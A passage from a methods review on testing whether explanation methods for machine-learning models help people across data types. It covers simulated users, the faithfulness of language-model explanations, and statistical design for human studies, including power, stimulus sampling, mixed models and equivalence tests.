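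SHAP had the same limit of ten copies, and its ranks varied widely even on the same images. On one set of retina scans, its average rank was 4.2 with one model and 12.1 with another. So these benchmarks don't support a fixed ranking of methods across data types, but they also don't show that data type causes the changes in ranking, because the model, dataset, metric and settings can all change it by as much.

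### Simulated users

A faithful explanation may still not help anyone, so some researchers use a trained model to imitate the person who reads it. Sun and colleagues call this model an agent. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Record the original model's outputs on a set of texts.
2. Train one agent to predict those outputs from the texts alone.
3. Train another agent on the same texts with the important words or phrases marked.
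4. Compare how well the two agents predict the original model's outputs on new texts.

The gain is the difference between the agents' scores, calculated in the same way as usefulness for people. Sun and colleagues measured it in F1, which combines the share of each category's cases that the agent finds with the share of its guesses that are correct. The largest gain was 7.9 points. Marking pairs of phrases gave the largest gains in 9 of the 12 comparisons, although these explanations tended to do badly on comprehensiveness. Someone who chose a method by faithfulness alone could therefore miss the one that helps the agent most.

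Testing an agent is quite different from testing a person. Hase and Bansal's participants studied 16 examples, whereas Sun and colleagues sampled 4,000 texts, which they split between training and testing their agents. The agents also had the same architecture as the original model, so they may have tended to make the same mistakes. People don't have this advantage, and they forget things and get tired.

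The agents also saw explanations of the test inputs, which Hase and Bansal avoided in forward simulation. The choice of which words to mark can reveal the model's output, although Sun and colleagues argue that it can't because marked words add nothing that isn't already in the text. For example, if a method marked the first word whenever the model answered "true" and the last word whenever it answered "false", an agent would learn this code from a few thousand examples and predict every output correctly, even though the marks contain no information about the model's reasons. Real methods are not this extreme, but any method that marks words supporting the model's answer gives some hint of that answer.

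This matters for comparing data types because agents and people may start from different levels of accuracy. Suppose an agent learns to copy an income model from a few thousand rows and predicts 98% of its outputs without any explanations. Explanations can then raise its accuracy by at most 2 points. If the agent predicts only 80% of a review model's outputs, they can add up to 20 points. Explanations could therefore seem far more useful on text simply because the agent already predicted the income model so well without them. Hase and Bansal's participants had plenty of room to improve on both tables and text.

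Sun and colleagues did not test usefulness with people. They rely on earlier work by Pruthi and others (2022), which they say found a strong correlation between simulated and human results. That is a good reason to consider simulated users for text. But Sun and colleagues also studied only text, so their work offers no evidence that simulated users would predict people's gains on tables or images.

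Chen, Johnson and colleagues proposed a broader version in 2022, called SimEvals. The agent gets the information a person would see and learns to do the person's task, such as predicting an output or finding a fault in the model. They reported that the agents' accuracy could identify which explanations would help people with a given task. The agent's failure is probably more informative than its success. If a well-trained agent can't extract the answer from an explanation after thousands of examples, people are unlikely to manage it after sixteen. If the agent succeeds, the information is there, but people may not be able to use it.

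### Language models as explainers and as test-takers

Language models can have two roles in these tests, and evidence about one is not evidence about the other. A model can be the explainer, which answers a question and writes out its reasons, or the test-taker, which reads an explanation and predicts what another model will do, as a human participant would.

A model's written reasons may sound convincing without describing how it reached its answer. One way to check them is to test whether readers can use them to predict the model's answers to similar questions. Suppose a model answers that a lemon floats in water "because citrus fruits float". A reader would expect it to answer that a lime floats too. If it answers that limes sink, its explanation has misled the reader, whether or not limes actually sink.

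Chen, Zhong and colleagues introduced this test in 2023, in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, and called the property counterfactual simulatability. The test resembles Hase and Bansal's counterfactual test, but the model being explained also writes the explanation. It measures an explanation's precision, which is how often the predictions readers draw from it are correct, and its generality, which is the variety of questions it covers. Explanations from the language models in the study had low precision, and the ones people found plausible were not more precise. Those models are now several generations old, so the result may not hold for current ones.

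In 2025, Limpijankit and colleagues extended the test from yes-or-no questions to longer outputs. Explanations helped people predict how a model would summarize news articles, but helped much less with predicting its medical suggestions. The researchers think the test may suit tasks that depend on skill better than those that depend on knowledge. Both tasks use text, so the results again differ within one data type. Neither study covered tables, so they don't show whether a language model's explanations transfer to that type of data.

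A language model used as the test-taker needs no training for each new method, can take thousands of tests in a day, and can process a review, a table row and a list of LIME weights in the same session. But income records and film reviews are popular public datasets, so the model's training data may include them along with their true categories. The model can also classify the sentiment of most reviews without help. The controls in Hase and Bansal's test are therefore just as necessary as they are with people, especially the baseline without explanations and the equal mix of right and wrong outputs.

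Simulated users may also get explanations in a different format from people. A language model usually receives a table row as a string of text, whereas a person sees columns side by side and can compare two rows at a glance. With an image, a person sees the highlighted patch, while the model may get only a description of it. A display that makes an explanation easier for people to understand may therefore make no difference to the model, and the model may have no difficulty processing a long list of weights that would overwhelm a person.

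Researchers should also avoid using the same language model to write the explanations and to take the test. A model may correctly interpret a vague phrase from its own explanation that people would misread. Asking a model to answer "as a loan officer" does not provide a new user group. Its answers may reflect how people write about loan officers more than how loan officers decide, and researchers can only tell how close the answers are by comparing them with those of real loan officers.

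### Agreement with people on each data type

A substitute that ranks methods correctly on each data type can still give the wrong answer about transfer. In this invented example, a simulated user overestimates people's gains by 2 points on tables and by 8 points on text:

| Method | Tables, people | Tables, simulated | Text, people | Text, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 8 | 10 | 4 | 12 |
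| Q | 5 | 7 | 1 | 9 |
| R | 2 | 4 | −2 | 6 |

Within each data type, the methods rank in the same order for the simulated user as for people. A developer who only needs the best method for text could rely on that ranking and would choose P. But every method helps people 4 points more on tables than on text, while the simulated user gains 2 points more on text. To show whether usefulness transfers, a substitute needs to have about the same error on both data types, so that the error cancels when we subtract one gain from the other. Automatic faithfulness scores can't meet this standard directly because they aren't in the same units as people's gains.

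The only way to check the error on a data type is to compare the substitute with people on that type. Agreement on text is no guarantee for tables, because the simulated user in the example would pass any test of ranking on text. The human results also have to be precise enough for the comparison to mean something. Suppose the true gains of different methods have a standard deviation of 4 points, and human tests measure each gain with a standard error of 5, about the same as in Hase and Bansal's experiment. Even a substitute that knew every true gain exactly would have an expected correlation with the measured gains of only about

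√(4² / (4² + 5²)) ≈ 0.62

With five methods, a correlation of 0.62 is easy to get by chance, so Hase and Bansal's results are too imprecise to validate a substitute. Larger human tests of a few methods on each data type would be a better way to validate one. If a substitute matched the human results, researchers could use it to compare more methods on more datasets of the same types.

For now, automatic scores and simulated users are more useful for screening. Sun and colleagues suggest using automatic tests to decide which methods to evaluate with people, and argue that unfaithful explanations should be excluded at this stage because they can hide a model's faults. Because the scores depend so much on the metric and the replacement, it would be safer to reject a method only if it does badly under several of them, on the type of data people will use it for.

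## Designing a study that can detect a difference between data types

To settle whether a method's usefulness transfers from tables to text, researchers need more participants than Hase and Bansal had. They also need more datasets, which are easier to overlook. They can plan such a study in six steps:

1. Name the tasks and users that the conclusion should cover.
2. Set the smallest difference between the two gains that would matter.
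3. Choose several datasets of each data type.
4. Match the models' accuracy and how hard they are to predict without explanations.
5. Assign people at random to datasets and methods.
6. Fix the analysis before collecting any data.

A useful description of the tasks and users might be "adults without training in machine learning try to predict the outputs of classifiers for short English texts and for tables with 5 to 20 columns". Researchers can use this to decide which datasets are eligible and whom to recruit.

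The smallest difference that matters depends on what people will do with the result. Suppose a method adds 10 points on tables, and a developer would use it on text only if it added at least 5, because explanations take time to read. The developer can accept a drop of up to 5 points from tables to text. Researchers should choose this limit before they see the results, because afterwards they could pick one that gives the answer they want.

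### Datasets and items as samples

Researchers routinely treat their participants as a sample of the people they could have tested. A standard test on 48 students and one set of film reviews therefore estimates how much the result would vary if 48 other students read the same reviews. But a claim about text also covers texts the students didn't read. Wolsiefer, citing a 1973 paper by Clark on language experiments, explains that if an analysis ignores variation between stimuli (the things participants respond to), its conclusions apply to other people only when they see exactly the same stimuli.

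*The generalizability crisis* argues that psychologists often ignore this variation. They allow for differences between people, but few do the same for stimuli, tasks or research sites, even when they clearly mean to generalise over them. Studies of explanations can have the same gap. *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (2026) allowed for differences between its 59 participants and between its 10 questions, but it used only two tables, one from telecoms and one from medicine. Its method did better on both, by a wider margin on the medical table, perhaps because participants knew less about medical terms. Two tables are too few to show how much tables usually differ. *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation* (1999) points out that using too few stimuli can also make it unclear what an experiment measures.

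The items in a study can vary more than the participants do. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) analysed 3,840 observations of whether people relied appropriately on an AI's advice about listings. The listings' difficulty had a standard deviation of 0.93 in log-odds, so if people rely appropriately on the advice about one listing 50% of the time, they would do so 72% of the time for a listing one standard deviation easier. Leaving differences between people out of the analysis did not change any estimated effect to four decimal places.

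One objection is that researchers rarely pick items at random. Schuurman (2011) summarises Raaijmakers's argument that careful matching, or counterbalancing so that each item appears in every condition for some participants, greatly reduces the bias from ignoring items. This is a good argument when people see the same reviews with and without explanations, because each review's difficulty then affects both conditions equally. It doesn't work for comparing data types, because researchers can't turn a review into a table row for half the participants, and two items that are equally hard to predict may still differ in how much an explanation helps.

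To get a fair sample of datasets, researchers can list all the available ones that fit their description and draw several of each type at random.

### Matching the two data types

Researchers can choose models with similar accuracy, such as 80% to 85%, and run a pilot in which people predict the models' outputs without explanations. They can then select items so that people predict about 65% of outputs correctly on both data types. They should check this match in a second pilot with new people, because some items will have looked hard in the first pilot only by chance.

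Items can be matched too closely. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, note that more uniform stimuli make an effect easier to detect but narrow the range of stimuli the conclusion covers. For example, researchers who study how people perceive faces often edit out facial hair, so their results may not apply to faces that have it. With text and tables, it is safer to match the averages and let the items vary around them.

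### How many people and how many datasets

Suppose researchers test U people on each data type, spread evenly over D datasets, with one dataset per person. The difference between the average gains on tables and text then has

variance = 2 × (s²/U + t²/D)

Here s is the standard deviation of measured gains among people who use the same dataset, and t is the standard deviation of the true gain among datasets of the same type. The 2 appears because both data types contribute error.

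Hase and Bansal's experiment gives a rough value for s. The difference between LIME's two gains had a standard error of about 6.65 points, and each condition had about four tests. If people were the only source of error, then 6.65² = 2 × s²/4, and s would be about 9.4 points. The calculations use the earlier assumption that t is 5 points. The table gives the standard error of the difference, in points, for several designs.

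| People per data type | 1 dataset each | 3 datasets each | 6 datasets each | 12 datasets each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8.0 | 5.6 | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| 48 | 7.3 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| 192 | 7.1 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 2.3 |

With 48 people per data type and one dataset each, the standard error is 7.3 points. Recruiting four times as many people lowers it only to 7.1, whereas spreading the original 48 over six datasets lowers it to 3.5. (Hase and Bansal's 6.65 looks better than 7.3 only because it leaves out variation between datasets. Including that variation would raise it to about 9.7.)

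With 48 people and one dataset of each type, an analysis that ignored variation between datasets would report a standard error of 1.9 points. If data type made no difference on average, this analysis would find a significant difference about 61% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. If t were 2 points, the rate would be about 27%. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, found that the false positive rate in simulated language experiments could be at least ten times the intended one. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012), an earlier paper by Judd, Westfall and Kenny, also shows substantial biases in analyses that ignore either people or stimuli.

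The standard error depends heavily on the assumed value of t. With 48 people and six datasets per type, it would be 2.2 points if t were 2 and 6.1 points if t were 10. A first study with several datasets of each type would therefore be worth running just to estimate t.

Six datasets are still a small sample, so a 95% interval based on them needs a multiplier of about 2.23 instead of 1.96, just as the interval based on three participants needed 4.30. With the 2.23 multiplier, the design has about a 74% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points and about a 26% chance of detecting one of 5 points.

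Researchers often aim for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of finding a significant difference if the true difference has a given size. This requires a standard error no larger than that size divided by 2.8. Starting from the 2020 standard error of about 6.7, the calculation for a repeat of the same experiment is

for 10 points: (6.7 / 3.57)² ≈ 3.5 times as much data

for 5 points: (6.7 / 1.79)² ≈ 14 times as much data

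Detecting a 10-point difference would require increasing the number of people per condition from about 4 to 14, and detecting a 5-point difference would require 56. These figures assume that the number of items per data type grows in proportion, from 64 to about 220 for the 10-point difference and 900 for the 5-point difference. If only the number of people grew, the error from the choice of items would remain. Even with more people and items, the result would apply only to film reviews and income records.

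No participant can answer 900 items, but a study can use that many by dividing them among participants. Judd and colleagues describe a design that splits 32 participants and 32 stimuli into eight groups, each with four people who respond only to that group's four stimuli.

An experiment with too few stimuli has limited power, no matter how many people take part. Judd and colleagues consider an experiment where each stimulus belongs to one condition, stimuli account for 30% of the variation, and the effect is half a standard deviation. By their formula, even with unlimited participants, the chance of detecting the effect is about 20% with 8 stimuli and about 70% with 32.

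### Testing each person on one data type or on both

A dataset belongs to one data type, but a person can work with both. Any tendency to gain more or less from explanations in general then affects both of that person's gains, and subtracting one from the other removes it. If a person's two gains have a correlation of r, the variance becomes

variance = 2 × (s² × (1 − r)/U + t²/D)

When 48 people each work with both data types, with six datasets per type and a correlation of 0.3, the standard error is 3.3 points, compared with 3.5 when each person works with one type. The precision barely improves because most of the remaining error comes from the datasets. The main advantage is that the study needs 48 people instead of 96, though each does twice the work.

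The disadvantage of testing each participant on both data types is carry-over, which happens when experience with one data type changes performance on the other. Suppose a method's true gains are 10 points on tables and 4 on text, but people who start with tables learn how to read the explanations and then gain 8 points on text. If half the participants start with each data type, and starting with text doesn't change the gain on tables, the average gain on text is 6 points. The measured difference between data types is 4 points instead of the true 6. Varying the order cancels carry-over only if it is equally strong in both directions.

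*Transferable XAI* shows that people connect what they learn about different models. In its main experiments, each participant worked with two related models. In the larger experiment, with 400 online participants, the models predicted different things, such as heart disease risk and diabetes risk. In the smaller one, with 222 online participants, the models predicted the same thing from partly different columns, such as weight and height instead of body mass index and blood pressure. Each participant did 20 trials, with the two models in random order.

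Everyone saw a table of column weights for the first model. For the second model, they saw no explanation, a separate table of weights, or a "transferable" explanation of how the weights differed from the first model's. In one example, age counted 1.6 times as much towards heart disease as towards diabetes, while average blood sugar counted about a fifth as much and in the opposite direction. The larger experiment had a fourth group, which saw the first model's weights again.

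Participants estimated the outputs that the weights implied. In the larger experiment, participants given the transferable explanation estimated the second model's outputs most accurately, for both health and air pollution. In the smaller experiment, the transferable and separate explanations were about equally good, and both were better than no explanation. The analysis accounted for differences between participants and between cases.

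For designing a study, the results for the first model are more important. In both experiments, people with the transferable explanation also made better estimates for the first model, although everyone saw the same form of explanation for it. What people see for one model can therefore affect how well they understand another. (Part of the improvement may have come from the weights themselves, because the researchers fitted the two models' weights together for the transferable explanation.)

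Carry-over can also cause mistakes. In a preliminary study with 14 students, one who had no explanation for the second model copied the first model's weights, even onto unrelated columns in the same positions.

All of these tasks used tables, and the researchers don't propose their method for images, audio or language. We therefore don't know how much people carry over from tables to text. They could carry over a habit, such as looking only at the largest weight, even though they can't copy a column's weight onto a word. Time is also a practical concern, since even 20 trials with their follow-up questions took a median of 70 minutes or more.

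When participants are easy to recruit, as crowd workers are, it is simpler to give each person one data type. When participants are scarce specialists, researchers may need to test each person on both. Researchers should then randomise the order, have each person finish one data type before starting the other, and plan a separate analysis of the data type each person saw first, because carry-over can't affect those results.

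### A model for the analysis

A mixed model estimates average effects and how much those effects vary between people, items and datasets. For one explanation method, it could be

log-odds of a correct prediction = a + b × phase + c × type + d × phase × type
+ (u₀ + u₁ × phase) for the person
+ (v₀ + v₁ × phase) for the item
+ (w₀ + w₁ × phase) for the dataset

The phase is −½ before people see explanations and +½ afterwards, and the type is −½ for text and +½ for tables. The average gain is b, and d is the gain on tables minus the gain on text, which is the difference the study is designed to detect. The terms u₀, v₀ and w₀ let overall accuracy vary between people, items and datasets, and u₁, v₁ and w₁ let the gain vary between them too. The spread of w₁ corresponds to t, but in log-odds. Researchers can convert the results to percentage points by calculating the model's predicted accuracy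 for each phase and data type.

Leaving differences in how much people gain out of a model can make the standard error of the average effect too small. Truss and colleagues planned a model in which the added text helped everyone equally. When they let the effect vary, its standard deviation between people was 0.49 points on the rating scale, larger than the average effect of 0.35. If the effects follow a normal distribution, about a quarter of people gained nothing or did worse. The average effect was still significant, but a weaker one might not have been.

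To compare several methods, researchers can give each its own a, b, c and d. They should do the same for a control group that repeats the test without explanations. Subtracting the control group's d from LIME's removes any difference between the two data types in how much people improve through practice. If the control group is as large as LIME's group, the subtraction raises the standard error from 3.5 to about 4.0 points.

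The plan should also say what to do if the data can't support every term. *Learning from How Users Interpret* (2026), a study of explanations for recommendations, started with separate terms for participants and trials but had to drop the one for trials. In a comparison of data types, u₁ and w₁ should be dropped last, because they determine how precisely the study measures the difference between gains. If the model still fails, researchers can calculate the average gain for each dataset and compare the six table averages with the six text averages in a t-test.

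### Sharing information across methods

If a study tests several methods, a multilevel model can also adjust each method's difference between data types. The adjustment, called partial pooling, is

pooled estimate = average + k × (method's estimate − average)

k = m² / (m² + SE²)

SE is the standard error of the method's estimate, and m is the standard deviation of the true differences among methods. In Hase and Bansal's experiment, the average difference was 3.2 points and LIME's was 10.3. If m is 4, then k is 0.27 and LIME's pooled estimate is 5.1 points. If a new study found the same 10.3 points with an SE of 3.5, k would be 0.57 and the pooled estimate would be 7.3 points.

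Partial pooling makes sense only if the methods are similar enough that results for one help estimate results for another. Prototype explanations, which replace part of the model, may not belong in the same pool as LIME. Pooling also can't remove an error that all the methods share, such as one caused by choosing text datasets that happen to suit explanations badly.

### Adding a second user group

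Testing two user groups, such as crowd workers and doctors, lets researchers check whether the difference between data types is the same in both groups. Both groups should use the same datasets, and the people in each should be about as familiar with one data type as with the other, as many doctors are.

Suppose the 48 people per data type consist of 24 from each group, and the study uses six datasets of each type. The estimated difference between data types then has a standard error of about 4.0 points for each group, compared with 3.5 for a single group of 48. Reporting the groups separately therefore loses little precision, but comparing them is harder. If a dataset changes both groups' gains by the same amount, its effect cancels, and the standard error of the comparison is √(4 × 9.4²/24), or about 3.8 points. The study would then have 80% power only if the difference between data types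 were about 11 points larger for one group than for the other.

### Deciding whether a method transfers

A non-significant difference between data types doesn't show that a method transfers. If an effect is too small for the study to detect reliably, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* treats the result as a limit on how large the effect could be and doesn't conclude that there is none.

An equivalence test can support the claim that a method transfers. It assumes that the two gains differ by at least a limit chosen in advance, then checks whether the data rule this out in both directions. With a limit of 5 points and the usual 5% error rate, the gains count as equivalent if the whole 90% confidence interval for their difference lies between −5 and 5. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the test combines two one-sided tests, each with a 5% error rate.

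Showing that gains are equivalent across data types requires a precise study. With 48 people and six datasets per type, the 90% interval extends about 6.3 points on each side of the estimated difference, so the study couldn't show equivalence within 5 points even if that estimate were exactly zero. If the limit were 10 points and the true gains were equal, the study would show equivalence about 70% of the time.

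To have an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 5 points, researchers would need a standard error of about 1.7. They could get this with 25 datasets of each type and 8 people per dataset, or 400 people in all. Finding enough crowd workers is realistic, since Liu and colleagues recruited 1,296 people for each of their three tasks. Preparing 50 datasets, each with its own model and explanations, would be more unusual.

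Before applying a decision rule, researchers should check that the method helps on tables, since otherwise it has no usefulness to transfer. The limit should also be well below the gain on tables. With a limit of 5 points, a method that adds 4 points on tables and nothing on text could pass as equivalent. The rule for a limit of 5 points is then:

| 90% interval for the gain on tables minus the gain on text | Example | Conclusion |
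|---|---|---|
| Entirely between −5 and 5 | −3 to 4 | Transfers |
| Entirely below −5 | −14 to −6 | Transfers, with a larger gain on text |
| Entirely above 5 | 6 to 15 | Does not transfer |
| Anything else | −1 to 21 | Not known |

The last example is LIME's interval in Hase and Bansal's experiment. An interval from 1 to 12 points would also count as "not known", because it would show that the method helps less on text but leave unclear whether the loss is large enough to matter. If the interval ran from 1 to 4 points, the difference would be statistically significant, but the method would still count as transferring because the loss would be smaller than the developer's limit.
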